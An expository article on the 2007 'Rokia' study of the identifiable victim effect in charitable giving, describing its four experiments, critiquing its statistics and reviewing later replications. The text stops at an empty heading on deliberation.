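# The Rokia study: Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's "Sympathy and Callousness" (2007)

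## The question the paper asked and the theory behind it

In the Rokia study, people on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in a survey and could then give some of it to the charity Save the Children. They gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. They gave less to Rokia when her story came with the statistics, when they had just learned that people respond more to specific victims than to statistics, or when they had just done arithmetic problems instead of answering questions about their feelings. Neither learning about this tendency nor doing arithmetic increased donations among people who read only the statistics.

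In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported four experiments on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific, identified person than to unidentified or statistical victims with the same need. Statistical victims are people in need whom readers know only as a number, such as "three million children". The paper appeared online in March 2006 and in print in 2007, the year usually cited.

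### Individual and statistical lives

The distinction goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on how to value public programmes that prevent deaths. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, the post office will be "swamped with nickels and dimes" from strangers. But if the same people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

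Schelling set the girl's case aside because his topic was "not a particular death, but a statistical death", as Hammitt and Treich (2007) quote him in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. An economist can ask what people would pay for a slightly safer road without having to put a price on a particular person's life. Psychologists later studied what he had set aside, how people respond to a particular person at risk.

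Hammitt and Treich treat statistical and identified lives as ends of a continuum. When nobody knows who is most exposed to a danger, everyone's risk looks the same and the lives at stake are statistical. As people learn who is especially exposed or frail, those lives become identified. The hungry children in Save the Children's figures fit neither end well, because they were already hungry and were anonymous only because of how they were described. So the Rokia study compares two descriptions of need more than it compares Schelling's two kinds of death.

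The stock example is Jessica McClure, "Baby Jessica", who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in late 1987, when she was eighteen months old. Small and colleagues open with the more than $700,000 that the public sent her, then cite the £275,000 given for Ali Abbas, a wounded Iraqi boy, and the $48,000 for a dog adrift on a ship in the Pacific. (They date the accident to 1987 in their introduction but to 1989 in the lesson they showed participants, perhaps because they confused it with the television film about the rescue.) Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, write that similar spending on preventive health care could save hundreds of children, but they show no calculation.

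Stories like these explain why people believed in the effect, but they are poor evidence about its cause. Jessica was a blameless toddler who was constantly on television and would have died without help. Any of these facts might have led people to donate.

### What experiments had found by 2005

Jenni and Loewenstein were the first to pull the possibilities apart systematically. They listed four ways in which a victim like Jessica differs from a statistic:

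- The public knows a great deal about her (vividness).
- Her death is certain if nobody acts, while a statistical death is only probable.
- She makes up the whole of the group at risk, one out of one. People who will die in plane crashes this year are a few out of millions of passengers.
- The accident has already happened when people decide whether to help. The decision comes *ex post*, after the event, instead of *ex ante*, before it.

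They then wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed in one of these respects and asked 86 people to rate how important it was to act in each. If a factor causes the effect, more people should rate the scenario with that factor higher.

| Factor | The two scenarios | Rated as predicted | Rated the other way | Rated equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary on her way to her parents, or "a person" | 8 | 13 | 64 |
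| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from yogurt, or ten expected deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion | Saving 25 of 25 people killed at one interchange, or 25 of 50,000 killed nationwide | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing | Finding someone after exposure to a pesticide, or before it | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Only the proportion scenarios influenced half the raters. Another 41 people saw both versions side by side, so they could see that the same number of lives was at stake. Even so, 21 of them preferred to save 25 out of 25, while 3 preferred the national programme. The preference for preventing certain deaths nearly disappeared in the same side-by-side comparison (11 against 8).

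A follow-up with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport found slightly weaker evidence of the same pattern. Support for a pedestrian overpass that would save two lives fell as the total number of deaths rose from 4 to 112 to 1,700 (p = .06). Vividness again had no significant effect, even with a realistic news story and a photograph of the victim. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be due entirely to proportions, and wondered whether "percentage of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name.

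This is thin evidence for that conclusion, because participants only rated public priorities and gave no money. Jenni and Loewenstein also concede that a programme which ends all deaths at an interchange may look more effective, or more believable, than one that saves 25 people in 50,000. The proportion account is closely related to the drop-in-the-bucket explanation, which holds that people give less when the problem looks so large that their gift seems to change nothing. This matters for the Rokia study because an appeal that mentions 11 million hungry Ethiopians can prompt that reaction, which can be explained without a theory of sympathy.

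In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) doubted that proportions fully explained the effect of identifying a victim. Schelling had written that a particular death invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", which sounds like a claim about emotion. But identifying a victim normally means telling people something about her, and they may respond to what they learn. Small and Loewenstein therefore gave people almost no information about the victim and varied only whether she had already been picked or was about to be.

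In their laboratory version, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and students who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. In the field version, 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh earned $5 for a survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. People gave $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it said the family had yet to be chosen. Neither letter identified the family.

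These are the cleanest results in the early literature, because photographs and sad details cannot explain them. Small and Loewenstein acknowledge that the results leave the role of emotion open. When they showed the Habitat letters to 42 students and asked how sympathetic they felt, the answers were much the same for both versions, though the students had no money at stake.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, supplied some of the missing evidence on emotion and found a limit on the effect. They told students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, and asked how much they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000. The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and it would save all eight or none, so the proportion of children the money could save was the same in both cases. Some students got no identifying details, while others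 got ages, ages and names, or ages, names and pictures.

Average pledges for the single child rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with full details. Identifying the group of eight made almost no difference, with averages of 44 shekels without details and 43 with them. With full details, students also pledged more for the one child than for all eight together. This is the singularity effect, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to a group of identified people. When the children were anonymous, students pledged about as much for eight as for one. This is a case of scope insensitivity, which means giving or caring roughly the same amount however many people are affected.

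A later experiment in the same paper used real money. The single identified child received an average of 6.37 shekels, compared with 3.22 for the identified group. Students also reported more distress over the single identified child, and those who reported more distress gave more. When Kogut and Ritov adjusted statistically for distress, the pattern in pledges weakened but did not disappear.

Two details in Kogut and Ritov's work fit less well with the later Rokia study. Their conditions differed in how worried, upset and sad participants felt, but not in ratings of "sympathy and compassion". They also mentioned research then under way which suggested that the pattern held only for victims from the giver's own social group. If so, a girl from Mali was unlikely to produce the effect among people in Pennsylvania.

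### Inconsistent, and in which direction?

Small and colleagues turned to a practical question. Can people learn to value lives consistently, and if they do, which way will they move?

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic argue that there is no correct value for a life and no correct amount to give to a stranger in need, so nobody can show that donors give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. Donors do treat the two differently, however, which is inconsistent from a utilitarian standpoint, on which every life counts the same. The researchers also think the pattern is wasteful, since money concentrated on one victim would often do more good if spread over many.

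Not everyone thinks the identifiable victim effect is a mistake. Jenni and Loewenstein report that the philosopher Douglas MacLean held that costly rescues make no economic sense, while another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, thought it immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Someone who agrees with Gibbard is applying a different principle and is not being inconsistent. Jenni and Loewenstein thought that whether the effect is a mistake depends on its cause. If proportions drive the effect, it is hard to defend, because almost any hazard can have a large or a small reference group depending on how one describes it. For example, a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible.

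If the bias is an inconsistency, a donor can correct it in more than one way. Suppose she would give $3 to Rokia but $1 in response to the statistics. On learning this about herself, she could become consistent by giving $3 in both cases, $1 in both, or $2 in both. Her choice would matter a great deal to a charity, but it can't be predicted from the definition of the bias, so an experiment was needed.

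### Why thinking should lower giving

Small and colleagues expected donors to even out their giving by giving less to identifiable victims, rather than more to statistical ones. They reasoned from dual-process theory, the view that people think in two distinct ways. One is affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which here is mainly sympathy for a victim. The other is deliberation, which is slow, effortful and calculating. Specific, personal and vivid targets tend to evoke affect, while abstract ones tend to prompt deliberation. For example, a photograph of Rokia should stir a feeling that a 42 percent drop in Zambian maize production does not.

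Affect also arises before slower reasoning, according to a line of theory that began with the psychologist Robert Zajonc in 1980. Reasoning can still weaken the feeling afterwards, and Small and colleagues cite work by Timothy Wilson and others in which people who deliberated suppressed their first reactions. So a donor who feels sympathy for Rokia and then starts to think about the scale of hunger or other uses for the money should feel less sympathy and give less.

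On this account, statistics evoke little feeling, so deliberation has little to suppress. Deliberation doesn't produce feeling either, so gifts that were already low stay low. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic therefore hypothesized that thinking analytically about the value of lives would reduce giving to an identified victim (Hypothesis 1) but leave giving to statistical victims unchanged (Hypothesis 2).

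Hypothesis 2 is the less secure of the two, because deliberation could also lead to a larger gift. Loewenstein and Small accept this in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* (2007), a longer statement of the theory. They compare sympathy to the scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz*, caring but irrational, and deliberation to the tin man, rational but uncaring. They argue that a person can work out that an amorphous charity such as United Way deserves support, and give without feeling anything. Or a person unmoved by dysentery in Africa can imagine their own child falling ill, and so come to feel sympathy. Either route would raise gifts to statistical victims. But Loewenstein and Small doubt that deliberation achieves much by itself, and write that without sympathy to drive it, it is "of no more use than a disconnected computer".

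Small and colleagues similarly concede that deliberation can sometimes increase help. They cite an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which participants decided who should get subsidised AIDS drugs. Political liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection when distracted by a mental task, but helped blameworthy and blameless patients equally when not distracted. Small and colleagues conjecture that deliberation might likewise help victims from other countries, for whom people often feel little at first. Yet they predicted that deliberation would reduce help for Rokia, who was also from another country. Presumably her photograph and story explain the difference, but the theory doesn't predict which victims will arouse enough feeling for deliberation to reduce it.

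To test their hypotheses, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic used three methods to make people deliberate. The teaching intervention was a short lesson telling readers that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The joint appeal was a letter that showed Rokia's story together with the hunger statistics. Priming gave people a task meant to put them in a certain frame of mind before an unrelated decision. The task was either a set of calculations or a set of questions about feelings.

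Together, the hypotheses predict an interaction, meaning that the effect of one experimental factor depends on the level of another. In Kogut and Ritov's study, for example, full identifying details added about 37 shekels to pledges for a single child but nothing to pledges for a group. Small and colleagues report the size of such effects as partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of variation in the outcome that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. A value of .04 means that the factor accounts for 4 percent of that variation, which falls between the conventional benchmarks of .01 for a small effect and .06 for a medium one.

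## The four donation experiments and their results

### The procedure and the two appeals

All four experiments used nearly the same procedure. An experimenter approached people on or around campus and offered them $5 to fill in a short survey about technology products. Each person then received five one-dollar bills, a receipt, a blank envelope and a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. They read the letter, marked on a form how much they were giving, from $0 to $5, and handed back the papers and any donation in the sealed envelope. People who gave nothing also returned an envelope, so they could refuse without the experimenter seeing.

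Everyone read that donations would help relieve "the severe food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia". The rest of the letter depended on the condition. People in the statistics condition read four facts from Save the Children's website:

- Food shortages in Malawi affect more than three million children.
- Maize production in Zambia has fallen 42 percent since 2000 because of poor rains, and an estimated three million Zambians face hunger.
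- Four million Angolans, a third of the population, have had to flee their homes.
- More than 11 million people in Ethiopia need food aid immediately.

People in the Rokia condition saw her photograph and read that any money they donated would go to her. They also read that she was "desperately poor" and faced severe hunger or even starvation, and that their gift would change her life for the better. According to the appeal, Save the Children would work with her family and community to provide food, schooling, basic medical care and hygiene education. Rokia lived in Mali, in West Africa, so her story did not quite match the crisis named in the letter. The two appeals also differed in several ways besides whether they identified a victim, and later researchers examined those differences.

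The table gives the average donations in each study.

| Study | Participants | Before the appeal | Rokia | Statistics | Rokia with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | |
| 1 | | Lesson about the bias | $1.36 | $1.26 | |
| 2 | 99 | Lesson, in one of two wordings | $1.00 to $1.43 | $1.00 to $1.43 | |
| 3 | 159 | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 | $1.43 |
| 4 | 165 | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 | |
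| 4 | | Calculations | $1.19 | $1.54 | |

### Study 1: teaching people about the bias

In Study 1, a random half of the participants read the lesson about the bias before the appeal. The lesson explained that people react "more strongly" to specific victims, and contrasted the $700,000 donated for Baby Jessica with the weaker response to the thousands of children who will die in car accidents in the coming year.

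The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia by about half, from $2.83 to $1.36. It hardly changed gifts from people who read the statistics, who gave an average of $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it. This difference in the lesson's effect was statistically significant (interaction F(1,115) = 5.32, p < .05, ηp² = .04). F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a larger F is less likely to arise by chance.

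Small and colleagues also report that, overall, Rokia received more than the statistical victims ($2.12 against $1.21, F = 6.75, ηp² = .06) and people gave less after the lesson than without it ($1.31 against $2.00, F = 4.15, ηp² = .04). Both effects come from the people who read about Rokia without the lesson. They gave an average of $2.83, while the other three groups together averaged $1.26 (t(117) = 4.06, p < .001).

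Many people gave nothing, so the gifts were far from the bell-shaped distribution that this kind of analysis assumes. The researchers reran the test with an ordered probit regression, which treats the amounts from $0 to $5 as ranked categories, and the interaction remained significant (p < .03). The researchers don't report what share of each group gave anything, so the lesson may have stopped some people from giving or led most to give a little less.

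The evidence that the lesson left gifts to statistical victims unchanged is weaker than the evidence that it reduced gifts to Rokia. Gifts to statistical victims rose by 9 cents in the study. If the groups were about equal in size, the printed tests imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 85 cents to a rise of about a dollar. A rise of 50 cents would matter a great deal to a charity, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect it.

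After recording their donations in Study 1, participants also rated how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic and how touched they felt, how much moral responsibility they had to help, and how appropriate it was to give. The researchers combined the five answers into one score. Neither the appeal (p = .18) nor the lesson (p = .63) had a significant effect on it, and the interaction between them was not significant either (p = .16).

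This fits poorly with the theory that Rokia gets more because she arouses more sympathy. Small and colleagues suggest in their general discussion that the lesson may have led people to treat their feelings as less relevant to the decision, or that feelings may persist after people stop acting on them. Either would explain why the lesson reduced gifts without reducing reported feelings, but not why people who read about Rokia didn't report clearly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Perhaps the questions were too crude to detect the difference, or people adjusted their answers to fit the amount they had just given.

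The researchers put more weight on the correlation between feelings and donations. It was .55 among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, and .39, .33 and .34 in the other three groups. They call this "at least suggestive" of a closer link between feelings and behavior when people face an identifiable victim.

The suggestion is weak because each group had only about 30 people. With 30 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .55 runs from about .24 to .76, which includes all three of the other values. The largest gap, between .55 and .33, is not statistically significant. Fisher's transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where their errors are easy to calculate, turns these into 0.62 and 0.34. The difference is 0.28, with a standard error of 0.27, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If the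 true correlations were identical, two groups of this size would differ by at least this much nearly a third of the time.

### Study 2: were people trying to please the researchers?

After running Study 1, the researchers learned of another possible explanation for its result. People who read that others give "more" to identifiable victims might take this to mean "too much". They might then give Rokia less because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect.

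In Study 2, all 99 participants read a lesson in one of two wordings. Half read, as before, that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, and the other half read that people react less strongly to statistics than to specific people. If participants were treating the lesson as a hint, the second wording should have led them to give more to the statistical victims.

Neither the wording (p = .32), the appeal (p = .79), nor the combination of the two (p = .94) made a significant difference. All four groups gave, on average, between $1.00 and $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that neither the wording nor a demand effect could explain the results of Study 1. They argued that "more" and "less" tell people little about the right amount to give, so participants could not have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

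Study 2 makes it less likely that the result depended entirely on the word "more". But both wordings compared the $700,000 for one child with the weak response to 10,000 children expected to die in car accidents, so someone reading either version might well have decided that the researchers disapproved of sentimental giving. The groups were also small, at about 25 people each. If gifts varied as much as in Study 1, the average gifts of two groups would have had to differ by about a dollar for the difference to be statistically significant.

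Study 2 also had no group without a lesson, so it can't show on its own that the lesson reduced giving. The low gifts to Rokia repeat Study 1's result only if people in Study 2 would have given her about $2.83 without the lesson. That is plausible, because people in Study 3 gave her $2.38 without a lesson, but those people were recruited for a different experiment.

### Study 3: showing Rokia together with the statistics

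Study 3 used the statistics themselves in place of the lesson. One group read about Rokia, another read the statistics, and a third read both in an appeal that asked for money for Rokia. The researchers acknowledged that the third group might give the most because it had the most information. But they expected it to give less than the group that read only about Rokia, because the statistics would remind donors of all the other people their gift would not help.

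Small, Loewenstein and Slovic had some reason to expect this from a second 2005 paper by Kogut and Ritov. In that paper's experiment, people gave more to a single identified victim than to an identified group when they considered only one of the two. When they could give to either or both, they gave similar amounts to each and less on average.

The joint appeal raised $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift by 40 percent. The three groups differed significantly (F = 5.67, p < .01, ηp² = .07). After correction for multiple comparisons, Rokia alone still raised more than the statistics alone (p < .01) and more than the joint appeal (p < .05). The joint appeal and the statistics alone did not differ significantly.

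The 95-cent fall is an imprecise estimate. If the three groups were about equal in size, the published test result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 cents to $1.70. The statistics may therefore have removed most of Rokia's advantage or only a small part of it.

Small and colleagues raise the drop-in-the-bucket explanation for this result. It would explain why people gave little in response to the statistics alone, and perhaps why gifts to Rokia fell.

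A $3 gift buys Rokia the same amount of food however many Ethiopians are hungry, so a donor who thought it would change nothing would be mistaken. But people often judge a benefit by the share of the problem it solves. Loewenstein and Small describe this as an error in weighing costs and benefits, in which people wrongly consider the size of the whole group when estimating how much good they can do. They also write that people who realize they can't help may come to see the situation differently and feel less sympathy. If that happens here, the two explanations overlap, because believing that a gift is a drop in the bucket would reduce giving partly by reducing sympathy.

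The researchers thought the drop-in-the-bucket explanation might account for part of the gap in donations between Rokia and the statistics in Study 1. They found it harder to explain the lesson's effect that way, because they considered the lesson unlikely to make people think of a large group of victims. This is not entirely convincing, since the lesson mentioned thousands of children dying in car accidents. But those deaths happened on American roads and had nothing to do with hunger, so a donor would have to connect them to a girl in Mali.

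### Study 4: calculating or feeling

To separate the two explanations, Study 4 left out the lesson and the joint appeal. Instead, 165 people did one of two short tasks before reading about either Rokia or the statistics. The tasks came from Hsee and Rottenstreich's *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), a paper on how people value things by feeling or by calculation.

People in the calculation condition answered five questions such as how many feet an object would travel in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. People in the feeling condition answered questions such as what one word described their feelings when they heard the word "baby". None of the questions concerned hunger or the number of people in need, so the researchers did not expect them to influence whether a donation seemed too small to matter.

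On average, people gave Rokia $2.34 after answering the questions about feelings and $1.19 after doing the calculations. They gave the statistical victims $1.45 and $1.54, respectively. The interaction between priming task and appeal was significant (F(1,160) = 4.67, p < .04, ηp² = .03). Averaged over both appeals, the effect of the priming task fell just short of significance (F = 3.49, p = .063). Averaged over both tasks, donations to Rokia and to the statistical victims did not differ significantly (F = 0.87, p = .35).

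These results fit the researchers' two hypotheses and are harder to explain as a drop-in-the-bucket effect. If calculating had made people think about how little their gift would achieve, gifts should have fallen most among people who read about millions of hungry Africans, but those gifts did not fall. They were already low, though, so they had less room to fall. Loewenstein and Small also cite evidence that people focus even more on proportions when primed to think "economically", so the calculation task may have encouraged drop-in-the-bucket reasoning after all.

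In Study 4, people who read about millions of victims gave only 9 cents more if they had just done calculations than if they had answered questions about feelings. Earlier work with these tasks suggests that calculation should increase such donations. *Music, pandas, and muggers* found that people who relied on feeling responded to whether something was present but paid little attention to how much of it there was, while people who relied on calculation responded more steadily to quantity. But everyone in Study 4's statistics condition saw the same numbers, so the experiment did not test whether calculation made people more sensitive to the number of victims.

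A more serious gap is that Study 4 had no neutral task, so it is impossible to tell whether the calculations reduced gifts to Rokia, the questions about feelings increased them, or both. The researchers' hypothesis requires that the calculations reduced gifts. The other studies favor this reading, since the average of $2.34 after the questions about feelings is close to the $2.38 and $2.83 that people gave Rokia with no task or lesson beforehand. But those people took part in other experiments, so the comparison is not randomized. The word "baby" in the questions about feelings may also have prompted warm thoughts about children, which would increase gifts to Rokia without making people more emotional in general.

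### Errors in the printed tests

The paper contains reporting errors in Studies 2 and 4, where the F values printed for the simple effects repeat those for the overall effects. A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other, such as the effect of the priming task on people who read about Rokia.

This hardly matters in Study 2, because the averages were so close together, but it affects the main result of Study 4. Small and colleagues report that the priming task changed gifts to Rokia, with F(1,160) = 3.49 and p < .01. The F and p values can't both be right, since they had just reported the same F with p = .063 for the overall effect of the task.

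The error is in the printed F, which doesn't match the printed effect size, ηp² = .05. For a comparison of two groups, ηp² equals F divided by the sum of F and the error degrees of freedom, here 160. F should therefore be about 0.05 × 160 / 0.95, or 8.4, which does give p < .01. The group averages and the printed interaction also imply an F of about 8 if the groups were equal in size. The F for people who read the statistics should be about 0.05 instead of the printed 0.87. These look like copying mistakes, and they don't change the conclusions of Study 4.

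### What the researchers concluded

Small and colleagues concluded that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", echoing the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Can Insight Breed Callousness?* (2005). The published title refers to "deliberative thought" instead, which suits Study 4 better because people don't gain insight into their own giving by doing arithmetic.

The lesson worked by its own standard, since it made people more consistent. It reduced the gap between the two appeals in Study 1 from $1.66 to 10 cents, but only because people gave Rokia less, and average donations fell by about a third. The researchers add that people can almost always find a worse disaster to compare with the one in front of them. The deaths of September 11 look small next to the genocide in Rwanda, which looks small next to AIDS in Africa. Such comparisons can easily reduce concern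 for the smaller disaster without adding much concern for the larger one.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic then call this reading "probably somewhat off the mark", because deliberation may sometimes increase giving. They cite the case of victims from other countries and work by Drolet and Luce, in which people felt less distress over an emotional trade-off when their minds were busy with something else. People may therefore sometimes need to think before they can feel, which fits badly with the assumption that feeling comes first. The researchers leave it to future work to establish when thinking comes first and when feeling does.

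Concentrating money on one victim may be wasteful, but people might give much less in total without identified victims. Small and colleagues therefore suggest that concentrating on identified victims may be a "second best" optimum, the best result available when the ideal one is out of reach. They do not conclude that charities should stop using stories like Rokia's. A charity can use a poster child to attract donations and then spend the money on its general work.

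Whether an appeal about an identified victim does more good than one based on statistics depends on how much good is lost when the money goes to that victim. In Study 3, Rokia's story raised $2.38 per person and the statistics raised $1.14. So even if every dollar had to go to Rokia, her appeal would do more good as long as a dollar spent on her did at least 48 percent as much good as a dollar spent on the wider crisis. If the charity could spend the money freely, it would lose nothing by using her story. But the letter in these experiments promised that any donation would go to Rokia, and a charity that promises this can't honestly spend the money elsewhere. The researchers also claim that identifying a victim raises more than "any other pitch", but they had compared Rokia's story only with one set of statistics and with a combination of the two.

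## Later experiments that tested the same claims

Small and colleagues concluded that an appeal about Rokia raises more money than statistics do, that adding statistics to her story lowers gifts to her, and that deliberation lowers gifts to her without changing gifts to statistical victims. Later researchers have tested these conclusions separately. Most of their experiments had more participants than the originals, but few gave participants money and then asked them to donate some of it.

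### Rokia against the statistics

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, list four differences between the two original appeals apart from whether they identified a victim:

- The Rokia appeal had a photograph, and the statistics had none.
- Rokia's appeal told a story, while the statistics came as bullet points.
- Readers learned what a donation would do for Rokia, but not how it would help the people in the statistics.
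- Rokia was a child, while the statistics covered whole populations, including adults.

Any of these could have raised donations to Rokia. For example, someone who wants to know what her money will buy might prefer the Rokia appeal even if she has no special feeling for a single child.

In their second experiment, Hart and colleagues used the same text for both appeals and changed only who needed help. One version named Rokia, and the other referred to "girls across the East African country of Kenya". The researchers moved Rokia from Mali to Kenya because they worried that the fighting in northern Mali since 2012 might affect people's answers. Each text came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. The photographs showed three different children, so that the result would not depend on one child's face. The researchers recruited 1,085 American adults online, told them they had a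 chance to win $50, and asked how much of it they would donate if they won.

People in Hart and colleagues' experiment offered $7.89 on average, and offers were nearly the same whether they read about Rokia or about girls across Kenya (F(1,1079) = 0.002, p = .96). The pictures had no significant effect on offers, either alone (p = .42) or in combination with the text (p = .41). The experiment also included the five questions about feelings from the original Study 1, and readers of the two texts again gave nearly the same answers (p = .82).

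This experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the original size. If the groups were about equal in size, the spread of the offers implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus $1.60 for the difference between them. So naming Rokia might have raised offers by as much as a fifth, but it almost certainly did not double them, whereas her full appeal in the original Study 3 did.

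The comparison group in this experiment read a story about many girls, not a list of statistics. The result suggests that a single named victim adds little to donations when two appeals are otherwise alike. The original Rokia letter might still raise more than the original list of statistics, because of its format or because it told donors what their money would do.

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated Studies 1 and 3 with hypothetical donations. They preregistered the work, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. They found no identifiable victim effect (ηp² = .000, 95 percent confidence interval .000 to .003). In the original Study 1, the choice of appeal had an ηp² of .06, twenty times the top of that range.

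Maier and colleagues suggest that scope insensitivity describes their results better, since people offered about the same amount for one girl as for millions of people. Offering the same amount would be a bias if larger problems deserve larger gifts, but not if a donor cares only about how much food her few dollars will buy.

### Hypothetical and real money

The main objection to these null results is that nobody gave up any cash, as donors in the original experiments did. Maier and colleagues' participants lost nothing, and Hart and colleagues' participants promised part of a prize they would probably not win. When giving costs them nothing, people may name a respectable amount whichever appeal they read, which could hide a difference that appears when they have to give real money. Both teams acknowledge the problem, and Maier and colleagues ask for a replication with real donations.

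As of late 2026, the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of replications, listed no real-money replication of Small and colleagues' study. The only replication it listed was by Maier and colleagues. The index may be incomplete, so a real-money replication may still exist.

Hypothetical money probably isn't the whole explanation. Kogut and Ritov's students pledged much more for a single identified child than for an unidentified one, even though they didn't have to pay. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) found that identification did not raise giving in two experiments with real money and 3,671 participants. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed and provisionally accepted the study before the results were known.

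Participants chose between taking 60 pence while a child in need received 10 pence, and splitting the money equally, with 50 pence each. In the first experiment, as in Small and Loewenstein's earlier work, some participants read that the researchers had already picked the child, and others read that the researchers would pick the child later. When participants knew how much the child would receive under each option, 93 percent chose the equal split if the child had already been picked, and 92 percent chose it if the child had not.

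Since 92 percent of participants chose the generous option anyway, telling them the child had already been picked could have raised that share by at most eight percentage points. Generosity also cost little, since giving up 10 pence brought the child an extra 40. In the second experiment, some participants learned the child's name, age, gender and nationality and saw a photograph, but they did not give more either. Vu and colleagues' experiments therefore count against the idea that identification reliably raises real giving. But they compared one child with one child, so they do not show whether people would give more to Rokia than to millions described by statistics.

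Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, came closer to that comparison. They paid people recruited online a $2 bonus, showed them a roughly five-and-a-half-minute video about drought and hunger in Somalia, and let them donate any part of the bonus. One version used photographs and stories of individual Somalis and their families, another used charts and statistics, and a third mixed the two. The analysis covered 460 people.

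The stories raised $1.02 on average and the charts $0.86. The 16-cent gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a separate regression estimated it at 19 cents (p = .052). These figures suggest that stories may really raise about a fifth more than charts, a much smaller difference than in the Rokia study. But the charts were professionally designed and came with a narrator, so they may have been more persuasive than the Rokia study's four printed facts.

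### Adding statistics to the story

There is better evidence that statistics reduce gifts to an identified victim. *Argument-inconsistency in charity appeals* (Erlandsson, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2016) tested appeals about the Syrian refugee crisis that asked for help for either one identified child or nine unidentified children, with or without a box of statistics about the crisis. The original Study 3 added statistics to Rokia's story but not to an appeal for a group, so it could not show whether statistics harm only appeals for identified victims.

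In Erlandsson and colleagues' first experiment, the statistics made people less willing to help the single identified child. They had no effect, or even a small positive one, on willingness to help the nine. The second experiment measured actual donations and again found a significant interaction. In the third, non-students who read both the child's story and the statistics donated less often than those who read only one of them.

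The third experiment is hard to explain if statistics merely weaken sympathy. The combined appeal should then do at least as well as statistics alone, since some sympathy for the child might survive. Erlandsson and colleagues propose that stories and statistics can each persuade people, but that mixing them makes an appeal inconsistent.

One of the co-authors, Sundfelt, had explored another explanation in a student thesis, *When Knowing More About a Crisis Decreases Charitable Aid* (2015). It concerned anticipated warm glow, the good feeling people expect to get from helping. Sundfelt reported that learning about victims who cannot be helped can reduce this feeling. Anticipated warm glow was also slightly more closely related to helping one identified victim than to helping nine statistical victims. This account resembles the drop-in-the-bucket explanation, but it only requires donors to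 expect less pleasure from giving, even if they still think their gift is useful.

Lee-Robbins and Adar's mixed video also did badly, raising $0.75 on average, about a quarter less than the story video (p = .003). It raised less than the chart video too, but not significantly. All three videos were about the same length, so the mixed video had only half as much story material as the story video. Donations may therefore have been lower partly because the researchers removed story material, as well as because they added charts. But if stories were simply more effective than charts, the mixed video should have raised an amount between the other two.

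Loss of sympathy does not explain the result well either. People who watched the mixed video were not significantly less upset than people who watched the stories, and most of the gap in donations remained after adjusting for how upset they felt. Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that viewers may have found a mixed message harder to follow, or that repeatedly switching between people and charts disrupted the video.

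Hart and colleagues' first experiment found no such effect. They showed 924 Americans an appeal from an invented charity for poor single mothers, set in either the United States or Kenya. The appeal featured one named mother, five named mothers, statistics about millions of mothers, or one mother together with the statistics. As in their other experiment, people said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give.

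The average offer was $12.83, and the four groups did not differ significantly (F(3,916) = 0.95, p = .41). If the groups were about equal in size, this result means no two averages were more than about $2.20 apart, or 17 percent of the average offer. The fall in the original Study 3 was 40 percent. The results were similar whether the mothers lived in the United States or Kenya.

Hart and colleagues note that all their appeals mentioned the mothers' children, so no version showed a single person in need. Also, the mothers were very poor but not at immediate risk of starving. Maier and colleagues' replication of Study 3 used material closer to the original and did not find the Rokia pattern either.

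The objection about money is stronger here than it is for the comparison between Rokia and the statistics. Neither Hart and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues used cash, and neither team found that statistics lowered giving. Erlandsson and colleagues' second experiment and the Somalia videos both involved real donations, and in both the statistics lowered giving. But Erlandsson and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment, where people only rated how willing they were to help. Slovic co-authored both the Rokia study and the refugee study, so counting the experiments overstates the support from independent researchers.

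### Deliberation

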